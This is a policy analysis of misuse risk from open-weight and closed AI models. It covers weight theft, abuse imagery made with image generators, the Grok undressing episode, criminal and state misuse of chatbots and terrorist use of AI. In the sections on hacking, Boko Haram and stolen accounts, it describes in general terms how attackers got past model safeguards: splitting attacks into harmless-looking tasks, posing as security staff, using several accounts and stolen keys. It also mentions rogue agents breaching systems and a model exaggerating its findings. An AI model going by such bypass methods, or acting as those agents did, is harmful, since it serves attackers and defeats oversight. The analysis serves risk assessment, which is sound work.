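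The table assumes that the theft happens, so each figure in the middle column still needs to be multiplied by the probability of theft. The 30% in the earlier example was invented, and the published work offers little to replace it. RAND's ratings describe whether one operation would succeed at one step against an average technology company with basic security. A complete theft may take several steps against a much better protected company, and the attacker may try many times, so nobody can turn those ratings into a yearly chance of losing a leading model's weights. Banerjee gives no probability either.

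### Models that nobody outside can use

Theft matters more for unreleased models, because nearly all their misuse risk comes from thieves and the developer's own staff. In the table, the six months before release add more risk per month than the four months after, because before release attackers could not have got the same help by bypassing the safeguards on a hosted service.

In August 2026, Anthropic described one such model, which it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it but used it heavily for coding and other internal work. At the same time, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

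Model 2 was not far ahead of what Anthropic sold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi calculates that its lead over Mythos 5 on a general index was only about a month of progress. Its lead was much larger on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3%. A bioterrorist would have gained little from stealing Model 2 instead of Mythos 5, but a government trying to catch up in AI research might have gained a lot.

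The unreleased models that employees described to Mills for the Axios report in November seem to be a bigger step. No public test shows how large the lead is, so nobody outside the companies can say how much a theft would add. But if the employees are right, the lag between closed and open releases understates what a thief could gain. The companies are considering keeping such models in-house permanently, which would also give thieves longer to try. It could make the weights easier to protect, however, since a model with no outside customers can run in fewer places. RAND also recommends letting staff use a model through systems that prevent them from copying it, which matters more if thousands of employees and AI agents rely on it every day.

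### Why a thief might gain little

Some people doubt that closed models are far enough ahead for theft to matter. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, Fortune (2026) reported that some researchers thought smaller, openly available models might already match much of what it could do. The researchers cited the security firm AISLE, which had examined several of the software flaws that Anthropic highlighted. In June, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead over China at only six to nine months (Axios). On this view, a spy agency that stole a model's weights would take a serious diplomatic risk for capabilities it could download for free within a year.

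The argument is strongest for attackers who need only a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to make a known virus. It is weaker for hacking, where a few months' advantage can be valuable. If a thief had published Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have had it while defenders were still using it to find flaws, and more than four months before an open model matched it at building exploits.

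China may also have good models that it hasn't shown anyone. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that this was quite possible and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise. If he is right, China's government, which perhaps has the best chance of stealing an American model, has less need of one. A stolen model would still be as useful to a country without strong models of its own, or to a buyer.

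A short lag means that a stolen copy loses its value quickly, so a thief who gets in once has an advantage for only a few months. But a thief who stays in the network can take the next model as well. State intrusions often go undiscovered for years, so a government might keep up with the best closed model for as long as its access lasted.

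## Image generators and abuse imagery

Image generators provide much better evidence than model thefts about what happens once many people have a model's weights. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model, but developers have published powerful image generators since 2022, and people often post the images they make online, where others can count them.

### From one release to thousands of variants

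An image generator makes a picture from a written description. Stability AI published the weights of one, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. Its filter for sexual images ran on the user's own computer, where the user could switch it off. The company had more control over its own service. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that Stability AI said it had filters against unsafe requests and pictures when people used its models "on our platform".

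Even without the filter, people could get only what the original model could draw. To get more, some fine-tuned it on sexual images or on photographs of a particular person. They often share the result as a small add-on file instead of a whole altered model. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes open image models as a "significant step-change" because people without technical expertise could now misuse them too.

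*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured the supply of image-model variants that make realistic pictures of real people. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity", which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some of the subjects were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women.

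Uploaders reported making such variants from as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on consumer hardware. On Civitai, 2,804 people had uploaded at least one "Celebrity" variant, and one of them had uploaded 975.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images, and they could not see what people did with the downloads. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% were tagged "nude", but Civitai bans sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide a sexual purpose. The study is therefore strong evidence that many people want these models, but it doesn't measure how many abusive images people made with them.

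Civitai enforced its rules on images of children more strictly. Hawkins and colleagues found no model variants there for making photorealistic pictures of minors, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse imagery.

### Abuse images in the training data

In June 2023, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, warned in *Generative ML and CSAM* that open models were producing increasingly realistic pornography. They expected images indistinguishable from photographs to be common very soon. They also reported that people were using the same models and techniques to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

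That December, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) described a search for real abuse images in LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion online images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 and other models. The researchers compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, so they did not have to look at the pictures. IT World Canada reports that a Canadian child-protection centre then confirmed matches where it could. The study found more than 3,000 suspected abuse images, about a third of them confirmed.

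These figures are minimums, because the researchers checked only part of the dataset and fingerprints can't identify abuse images that nobody has catalogued. Stability AI said it had filtered the data before training, so the model may have learned from fewer abuse images than the dataset contained.

According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford researchers thought the images were probably affecting what AI tools could produce. That is plausible, but removing them from the training data would probably not have prevented the tools from producing abuse imagery. A model can combine things it has learned separately, so it may not need to have seen any. Filtering is therefore harder here than in biology, where removing the right documents can leave a model without facts it needs. A developer would probably have to leave out all sexual images, and users could still fine-tune the model on them.

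LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, took it down after the study. It published a cleaned version in 2024 with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned'* (2024). The cleaned version may help developers who train new models, but it doesn't change models that people have already trained and downloaded.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

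The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British nonprofit that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to get it removed. Its first study of AI-made imagery, *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), covered one dark-web forum for a month. Users had posted 20,254 AI-made images, many of them legal. Analysts assessed the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and found that 2,978 broke UK law. They repeated the study on the same forum the following spring, this time assessing every image.

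| Period | What the IWF covered | Criminal AI-made imagery |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | One forum | 2,978 images |
| March to April 2024 | The same forum | 3,512 images |
| 2024 | All its work | About 7,000 items, including 13 videos |
| 2025 | All its work | 8,029 items, including 3,443 videos |
| First half of 2026 | All its work | 6,310 images, not counting videos |

The 2024 total is the IWF's combined total for 2024 and 2025 minus the 2025 figure. Growth has not been steady. The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, to 4,586, while the number of videos rose more than 260-fold. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the IWF then found more still images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

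The imagery also became more realistic, as the Stanford and Thorn researchers had expected for pornography. In the first forum study, 82% of the AI-made images of children were realistic enough for UK law to treat them as photographs, and six months later the figure was 90%.

It is harder to tell how much more of this imagery people are making. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the number of videos found depends partly on where IWF analysts look and what the public reports. The IWF also can't see files that people keep on their computers or exchange over encrypted networks, so the true total is higher by an unknown amount. AI-made images were about 1% of the abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

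A small share can still do serious harm. Offenders train models on pictures of real victims, some of whom are now adults, and use the models to produce new images of those victims.

### Which figures point to open models

The most direct evidence comes from the second forum study, IWF's *AI CSAM Report Update*, in which analysts examined the metadata (information stored inside an image file) of 12,148 images. Only 1,675 images had useful metadata, and analysts could identify the main model for 1,290 of those. At least 897 were made with a model that anyone could have downloaded from a public site. Some of the others may have been made with models that offenders had trained on abuse imagery.

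The metadata ties only about 7% of the forum's images to a publicly downloadable model, and those images probably came from a few people. The IWF still has good reason to think open models produced most of the rest, because offenders say they prefer them. *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that some dark-web communities advise against hosted services, including xAI's Grok Imagine, because the host might be able to identify users. Some forums ban people who try to use hosted services. But these communities care unusually strongly about anonymity, so their preferences may not be typical of everyone who makes such images.

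| Figure | Can it be tied to open models? |
|---|---|
| 34,439 deepfake variants on Civitai | Yes, but the number of pictures they produced is unknown |
| 897 images from the 2024 forum study | Yes |
| The forum's other 11,251 images | Probably in most cases, judging by what offenders say |
| 3,443 videos in 2025 | Only loosely; the IWF thinks new open video models may explain part of the rise |
| 6,310 images in the first half of 2026 | No; the published total doesn't separate them by model |
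| 420 reports from British children about suspected fakes of themselves | No |

The last row covers the first half of 2026 and comes from IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. There were 397 such reports in all of 2025. Many fakes of this kind come from "nudifying" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. Some websites that sell AI pornography run on a model that another company developed. People who would never install an open model can therefore still use one through a service whose owner has no interest in safeguards.

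### The Grok episode

A large AI company's own hosted service can fail just as badly. On December 29, 2025, Elon Musk's social network X added a feature that let users edit photographs with his chatbot, Grok. People asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, or to put them in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. With help from AI, it classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly three every second. The centre also estimated that about 23,000 appeared to show children. That figure must come from only about 100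 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by around 20%, and mistakes in judging age could add to the error.

A separate analysis supports the general scale. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Its figure is lower partly because it covers nine days and leaves out men and children.

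The figure of 3 million sexualised Grok images is not comparable with the IWF's count of 8,029 items. "Sexualised" includes pictures of adults in bikinis, many of which are legal, while the IWF counts only imagery of children that breaks UK law. The difference is therefore not evidence that hosted services cause more abuse than open models. Researchers could also sample Grok's pictures because it posted them publicly, but nobody can sample what people make on their own computers.

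The company limited the feature to paying users on January 9, but The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people without a subscription could still edit images at first. Sixteen days after the launch, on January 14, the company added technical restrictions on undressing people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

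By then the company was under pressure from several governments. Indonesia and Malaysia announced they would block Grok, and Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, called the situation disgusting and shameful, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). The British government also pressed X to comply with UK law. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to an NBC News report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

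Both estimates cover only the period before the restrictions, so they can't show how well the restrictions worked. The restrictions also did nothing about pictures that people had already saved. But governments and Apple had a company to pressure, and that company could change what every user got, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do.

The episode also shows how much convenience matters. People could already make similar pictures with open models, yet Grok produced millions within days of the feature's launch. It required no setup and was part of a social network people already used. When many people will commit a kind of abuse if it is easy, a careless host can do great damage even if open models offer the same ability.

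### How far the precedent carries

Much of this history should apply to language models. People can remove a language model's refusals about as easily as they switched off Stable Diffusion's filter, and altered copies spread in the same way. Recall also fails for the same reason as it does with image generators. The IWF found that small add-on files are especially hard to remove from circulation, because people can share them privately and use them offline.

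Evidence from image models also suggests that a new release can add harm even when older open models are available. Uploads of deepfake variants to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. The IWF saw offenders move to newer image models and recorded far more videos in the year several open video models appeared. The timing doesn't prove that the releases caused these changes, but it is a good reason not to assume that a better model has zero marginal risk.

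However, the image record is a poor guide to how often people would use AI for mass murder. Once a model produces an abusive picture, the user has what they wanted, but someone who wants to start an epidemic still has to do the laboratory work and release the virus. There are also far fewer people who want to start an epidemic. In Righetti's main AI scenario, the central guesses imply that about five people worldwide would seriously try to make a biological weapon in a given year, whereas 2,804 people uploaded at least one "Celebrity" variant to Civitai alone.

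Making altered models harder to find could therefore prevent a great many abusive pictures but would do little to prevent attacks. But a host that can trace its users might deter some of those five would-be attackers, as such hosts seem to deter offenders on the forums the IWF studied.

Laws against abusive models may not transfer well to language models either. Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate child sexual abuse imagery. Such a model has no legitimate purpose for the public, so banning it does society very little harm. A language model without refusals can help a security researcher as well as a terrorist, so it is much harder to write a law that bans dangerous copies without also banning useful ones.

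Governments also had time to learn from the abuse of image models. The IWF first saw AI-made abuse imagery in early 2023, and Britain announced plans for its ban in February 2025. In those two years, the IWF could count many separate cases and report them to lawmakers. An AI-assisted epidemic might come without any smaller cases first, so waiting for similar evidence before restricting the release of a dangerous model would be much riskier.

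## Recorded misuse of language models since 2023

Nobody has publicly linked a language model to an epidemic, but since 2023 researchers, police and AI companies have described many smaller cases of people using these models for scams, hacking, spying and violent attacks. Most of the serious recorded cases involve closed models, partly because a company that hosts a model can see misuse that nobody would notice on a private machine. The record therefore might suggest, but doesn't establish, that the earlier formula exaggerates the danger of open weights.

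### Criminal chatbots

After Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, two American senators wrote to Meta about the risk that the model would be used for spam, fraud and malware. That summer, a seller on criminal forums offered WormGPT, a chatbot that would not refuse to write scam emails or malicious code. He reportedly built it on GPT-J, a small open model from 2021, rather than on LLaMA. The Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* names FraudGPT and DarkBART as similar tools.

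*Malla* (2024) examined 212 malicious services built on language models. Some sellers jailbroke a hosted model, such as one of OpenAI's. Others used an open model without safeguards, such as Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, an altered version of the Llama 2 model that Meta released in July 2023. Both groups sold access through a website, so buyers needed little technical skill. The researchers identified eight underlying models and 182 prompts for getting past hosted safeguards.

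A chatbot that criminals advertise as "uncensored" may secretly run on a closed model. In 2025, the security firm Cato Networks examined two newer products sold under the WormGPT name and found that one sent its requests to xAI's Grok and the other used Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. Google reported in early 2026 that Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a private, self-hosted system, relied on several commercial products, including Gemini.

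The harm these services did is hard to estimate. *Malla* describes what they offered, mainly malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites, but not how much money their customers stole. Criminals could do all of this before chatbots existed, so the models probably saved them time more than they made new crimes possible.

### Military and surveillance tools

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the military's main research academy, had used Llama 2 to build a tool called ChatBIT. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version on about 100,000 military dialogues so that it could answer questions and help process intelligence. Starting from an open model saved them the cost of training one from scratch. Reuters did not report that the Chinese military had used ChatBIT.

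Meta replied that its licence forbids military use, but it had no way to stop the researchers from using the weights. It also said that one outdated American model was irrelevant given how much China spends on AI, which is plausible, since Chinese companies soon published better models of their own. A few days after this reply, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

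In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to fix the code of a tool for monitoring social media. The users said it would report on protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. The tool appeared to run on one of Meta's Llama models. OpenAI could ban the users but couldn't switch off the tool, and it would probably never have learned of the tool if they hadn't asked a closed model for help.

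### Malware that calls a model

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described LAMEHUG, malware that hackers had emailed to government officials. The team attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model that Alibaba released in 2024, to generate commands for gathering information about the infected computer and copying documents. Skilled hackers could easily have written such commands themselves, so the model added little to what they could do.

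LAMEHUG used the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so Hugging Face could have cut off the accounts involved, even though anyone can download the model's weights.

The following month, the security firm ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The program, PromptLock, was a prototype by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded it to a site that checks files for malware. It wrote its attack scripts with the smaller gpt-oss model, which OpenAI had published only three weeks before ESET's announcement. PromptLock harmed nobody and should not count as a criminal attack, but it shows how quickly someone can build a new open model into malware.

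Villager, a tool that automates hacking tests, uses DeepSeek's models. The security firm Straiker reported in September 2025 that people had downloaded Villager about 10,000 times in two months. Security professionals also use tools like this, so the number of downloads doesn't show how many people used it in attacks.

| Case | Open model | What the model contributed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
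| WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J, reportedly | Scam emails and malicious code | Not measured |
| ChatBIT, 2024 | Llama 2 | A base for a military assistant | None reported |
| Monitoring tool, 2025 | Llama, apparently | Analysis of social media posts | Possible surveillance of protesters |
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Commands for collecting files | Spying on Ukrainian officials, extent unpublished |
| Villager, 2025 | DeepSeek | Automation of hacking steps | No confirmed victims |
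| PromptLock, 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | Attack scripts | None; a research prototype |

None of these cases comes close to catastrophic misuse. That has remained true so far with the much stronger open models of 2026. In the first month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody publicly tied a serious attack to it.

### What developers found on their own services

The best-documented cases on closed services did more damage. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude carried out much of the hacking, sorted through the stolen data and helped set the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a new filter to detect similar behaviour and shared technical details with the authorities, but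 only after the criminal had taken the data.

In November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. The hackers got past Claude's refusals by splitting the attacks into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security company. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

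Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and warning the targets. Some security researchers complained that its report contained too little technical detail for others to verify its claims. A developer of open weights could not have stopped a similar campaign by banning accounts, and might never have learned of it.

OpenAI and Google have reported many more cases, most of them less dramatic. Between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks, including scams, propaganda campaigns and hacking groups. It concluded that they were mostly adding AI to old methods. In January 2025, Google reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, mainly for research, translation and help with code. Later that year, Google found PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that used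 Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

Companies that host language models don't detect all misuse. In February 2026, the security firm Gambit revealed that a hacker had used Claude, with extra help from ChatGPT, to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts after Gambit had found the evidence.

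Closed models were also behind a different kind of incident in 2026. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems. These breaches may be very serious, but they should count as misuse only if someone deliberately directed the agents to attack.

### Violent plots and attacks

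In 2025, Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, knew of only one case in which a chatbot had discussed planning an attack, that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Nair, a journalist at LADbible, quotes Hall as saying that the absence of AI-enabled attacks "could suggest the whole issue is overblown".

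The number of known cases has since grown quickly. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had counted over 30 publicly known cases of terrorist, extremist or mass violence in which people had used AI for practical help. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation linked them to more than 70 deaths. AI did not necessarily cause these deaths, since an attacker who asked a chatbot about weapons might have killed just as many people without it.

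Broekaert and Webber (2025) also report the increase and date it to 2025 in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 (*Tell me how to make a bomb*, 2026). As expected, this count is lower than Tech Against Terrorism's, because it covers fewer regions and kinds of violence. The two counts probably overlap, so adding them would count some cases twice. Some of the growth may also come from police checking suspects' chat histories more often.

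Tech Against Terrorism's published totals don't separate open from closed tools. In individual attacks where the tool has been publicly identified, it is usually ChatGPT. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Press reports also connect ChatGPT to a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, later that year, and to a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026.

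OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account months before the attack, but the shooter had opened another one. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* reports that OpenAI did not contact the local police, although its safety team had recommended it. The company's monitoring picked up something alarming but didn't prevent the attack, because a ban was easy to get around and nobody passed the warning on.

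### Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from northeast Nigeria. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members of Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Both of the group's main factions used AI to help with weapons, plan attacks, keep their activities secret and review missions afterwards.

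ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing that the group had specialised units and internal training for AI. One former fighter explained the appeal to her: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy" (Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026)). This suggests that AI helps bomb makers even if the same instructions are available elsewhere, because asking follow-up questions may reduce accidents.

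The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The first four are closed. Meta AI and DeepSeek are harder to classify, because Meta and DeepSeek had both published the weights of their models but also offered them as hosted chatbots. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the former members described using jailbreaks, misleading prompts and several accounts to get around safeguards. Someone running a model with its safeguards removed on a private machine would need none of these methods, so at least some of the group's use must have been on hosted services.

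Interviews with former members are better evidence of whether the group used AI than of how much deadlier AI made it. They may misremember or exaggerate, and nobody can compare the group's attacks with those it would have carried out without AI. Many interviewees also described models older than those available today.

Newer closed chatbots still help plan terrorist attacks in tests. Juelich cites a November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the US government's auditor. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks when asked, including mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark in an October update.

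Whether this amounts to uplift is disputed. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reviewed only three public cases and found that AI had not given attackers a capability that would have been hard to get by other means in any of them. It also doubted that two of the three were clearly terrorism. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* cites experts who similarly say that a would-be terrorist can fairly easily find bomb-making instructions online without AI. This is a good argument about common weapons, but it is less reassuring about biological weapons, where a novice may need months of troubleshooting help that a search engine can't provide.

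### Why the two records aren't comparable

ChatGPT and Claude appear repeatedly in these cases, while the open models mostly helped with tasks that their users could have done anyway. This does not necessarily mean that closed models are the bigger problem.

A host can search its own records for misuse, but investigators learn about misuse of a private copy only if they seize the right computer and look for it. Suppose 100 criminals use hosted closed models and another 100 use private copies. If investigators identify the model in 40 of the hosted cases and four of the private ones, misuse of closed models will appear ten times as common in the public record. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

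Companies also differ in how hard they look for misuse and how much they publish about it. Anthropic's reports describe individual operations in detail, which makes Claude prominent in lists of AI-assisted hacking. A company that never looked for misuse, or kept its findings private, would have far fewer published cases. Comparing companies by their number of published cases could therefore make those most open about their failures look worse.

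Attackers also had good reason to prefer closed models for most of this period, because the closed models were better. The criminal who extorted 17 organisations wanted an agent that could hack for long stretches with little supervision. In 2025, the best open models were several months behind at this kind of work and harder to set up. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the remaining gap in hacking ability as real but narrowing. If it continues to narrow while closed services add stricter identity checks, some of these attackers will probably switch to open models, so their choices in 2025 are weak evidence of what they will use in 2027.

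Stolen accounts make the distinction less clear. In early 2025, Microsoft took legal action against a group that had used customers' stolen access keys to reach OpenAI's image models on Microsoft's cloud. The group then sold that access along with tools for getting past the safeguards. In a scheme like this, the developer sees requests from an apparently legitimate customer. Banning the account cuts off the victim as well as the criminals, who can move to another stolen key. This is still misuse of a closed model, but the identity check was on the account's owner rather than the person misusing it.

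Misuse of an open model on a hosted service can be mistaken for misuse of uncontrolled weights. LAMEHUG used a model with published weights, but Hugging Face had roughly the same power to cut it off as a closed developer would have had. A useful case tracker would therefore record separately whether the weights were public, who was running the model, and whether anyone had removed its refusals. The last matters because an ordinary DeepSeek chatbot poses different problems from a copy on a laptop with its refusals removed.

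Governments could collect some of this information. In November 2025, the US House of Representatives unanimously passed the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act (The Algemeiner, *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals*, 2025). The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorists' use of generative AI every year. A breakdown by model and type of access would make those assessments much more useful, although investigators would still miss private use that never leads to an arrest.

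The record of misuse is more informative about closed models than open ones. It shows that both state hackers and ordinary criminals can get past closed safeguards, so q, the share of misuse that does so in the earlier formula, is above zero. It doesn't show how large q is, because nobody knows how many people tried and gave up. It also can't show that private copies add little risk, because such copies would leave few traces even if they added a lot.

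### The absence of a mass-casualty attack

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of AI helping someone cause anything close to the 10,000 deaths in Righetti's threshold. Open models stripped of their safeguards have been available since 2023, and people have had unrestricted access to Llama 2 for more than three years, apparently without anyone using it to start an epidemic. This is reasonable evidence against the prediction that the early releases would quickly lead to catastrophe.

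Early open models such as Llama 2 were too weak to test the worry about today's models. Llama 2 could not have guided a novice through months of laboratory work. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. No open model matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks until June 2026, and nobody has shown that the one that did also matched it in biology. Open models capable enough to test the worry may therefore have existed for only a few months, or may not exist yet.

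Laboratory work also takes time. Someone who began trying to make a virus with help from the best open model of summer 2026 might easily still be working on it. A plot that police stopped might take another year to become public through a trial.

Even a long period without an attack would be weak evidence against a small estimate of yearly risk. In Righetti's main AI scenario, the chance of an AI-assisted or ordinary attack that kills more than 10,000 people is 1.05% a year. If that figure were right, there would be a 99% chance of no such attack in a given year, and it would take about 66 years for the chance of at least one to reach 50%. At the top of Righetti's range, almost 13% a year, there would still be about a 76% chance of two years in a row without an attack. The lack of an attack would be strong evidence only against much higher estimates, such as 50% a year, which would give two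 such years only a 25% chance.

Smaller attacks happen more often, so counting them can give a better idea of how widely terrorists use AI. But they are a poor guide to the largest attacks, because asking a chatbot about explosives takes far less skill and patience than making a virus. Broekaert and Clarke, who studied how the Islamic State adopts new technology, warn counterterrorism agencies not to overlook rare, unexpected events or the problem posed by open-source models. The two could easily coincide, because the authorities have fewer chances to notice a plot in advance when the plotters use a model stripped of its safeguards on a private computer.

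### Predicting the first major attack

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) tries to predict what such an attack would look like by imagining that it has already happened and working backwards to the mistakes that led to it. The paper examines how errors by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions. Juelich co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent of the Boko Haram research.

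Stephen Casper, another co-author, told Pazzanese that they define a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They chose these thresholds because some laws on leading AI models use similar ones. An attack could therefore qualify without killing anyone, and the threshold is far below Righetti's. The first such event could happen much sooner than a catastrophe, and might be a conventional hacking operation rather than an epidemic.

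Casper expects that a very large AI-enabled attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards. This fits the evidence reasonably well, since closed models with weak protections have already helped attackers and open models are becoming capable enough to replace them. But the prediction gives no relative odds for the two, so it is little help in dividing the total risk between them. It also doesn't clearly cover stolen weights, since a thief could strip all the safeguards from a well-protected closed model.

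An attack that used a well-protected closed service would count against the prediction. But after an attack, almost everyone would be tempted to call the model's safeguards poor because they had failed. A fair test therefore requires deciding beforehand which closed models count as poorly protected. One possible standard is whether an expert can find a universal jailbreak within a day. GPT-5.5 would have failed that standard, since the UK AI Security Institute broke its safeguards in six hours. If most other closed models would fail too, the prediction rules out very little.

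## What still limits misuse once access is unrestricted

Someone with an unrestricted model still has to run it, follow its advice, obtain materials, avoid the police and find a target that can't stop the attack. Keeping weights closed prevents little harm if almost everyone would fail at these steps even with the model, but much more if AI makes most of them easy.

### Paying for the computing

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, the file is 1.4 terabytes. Holding it in memory requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or five newer ones with 288 gigabytes each. The model also needs working memory, so a realistic minimum is a server with eight of the newer chips. At an assumed price of $6 per chip per hour, renting that server costs $48 an hour, or about $35,000 for a month of continuous use.

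A person who only wants advice needs far less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices had AI help with laboratory work for eight weeks, and the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens. Those tokens would cost $7 if a company that runs open models charged $5 per million. Renting the whole server for all 156 hours of the trial would cost about $7,500, still less than Righetti's lowest figure for laboratory equipment.

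Computing costs limit the scale of hacking, but hardly limit a lone attacker who wants help with biology. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack cost about $46 per run with GLM-5.2, so one attempt on each of a thousand similar networks would cost about $46,000. A ransomware gang could afford that, but running all the attempts at once would take many chips, and a cloud company might notice.

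Attackers can also avoid the hardware problem. A host in a country with lax enforcement could sell access to a model stripped of its safeguards without asking who the customers are. If the authorities closed that host, another could load the same weights. Attackers could also use smaller models, including distilled ones, which need less hardware. Epoch AI estimates that models that run on home graphics cards match the leading models within a year, which suggests that the hardware requirement delays patient attackers more than it stops them.

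### What novices achieved in the laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. The laboratory trial tested whether novices could turn that knowledge into practical results. It had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, and ran from June to August 2025, while earlier public studies of hands-on work were short or had at most ten participants. Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors.

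Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and up to 39 four-hour sessions, but no teaching except safety training and a short introduction to AI. The tasks used a harmless virus and represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

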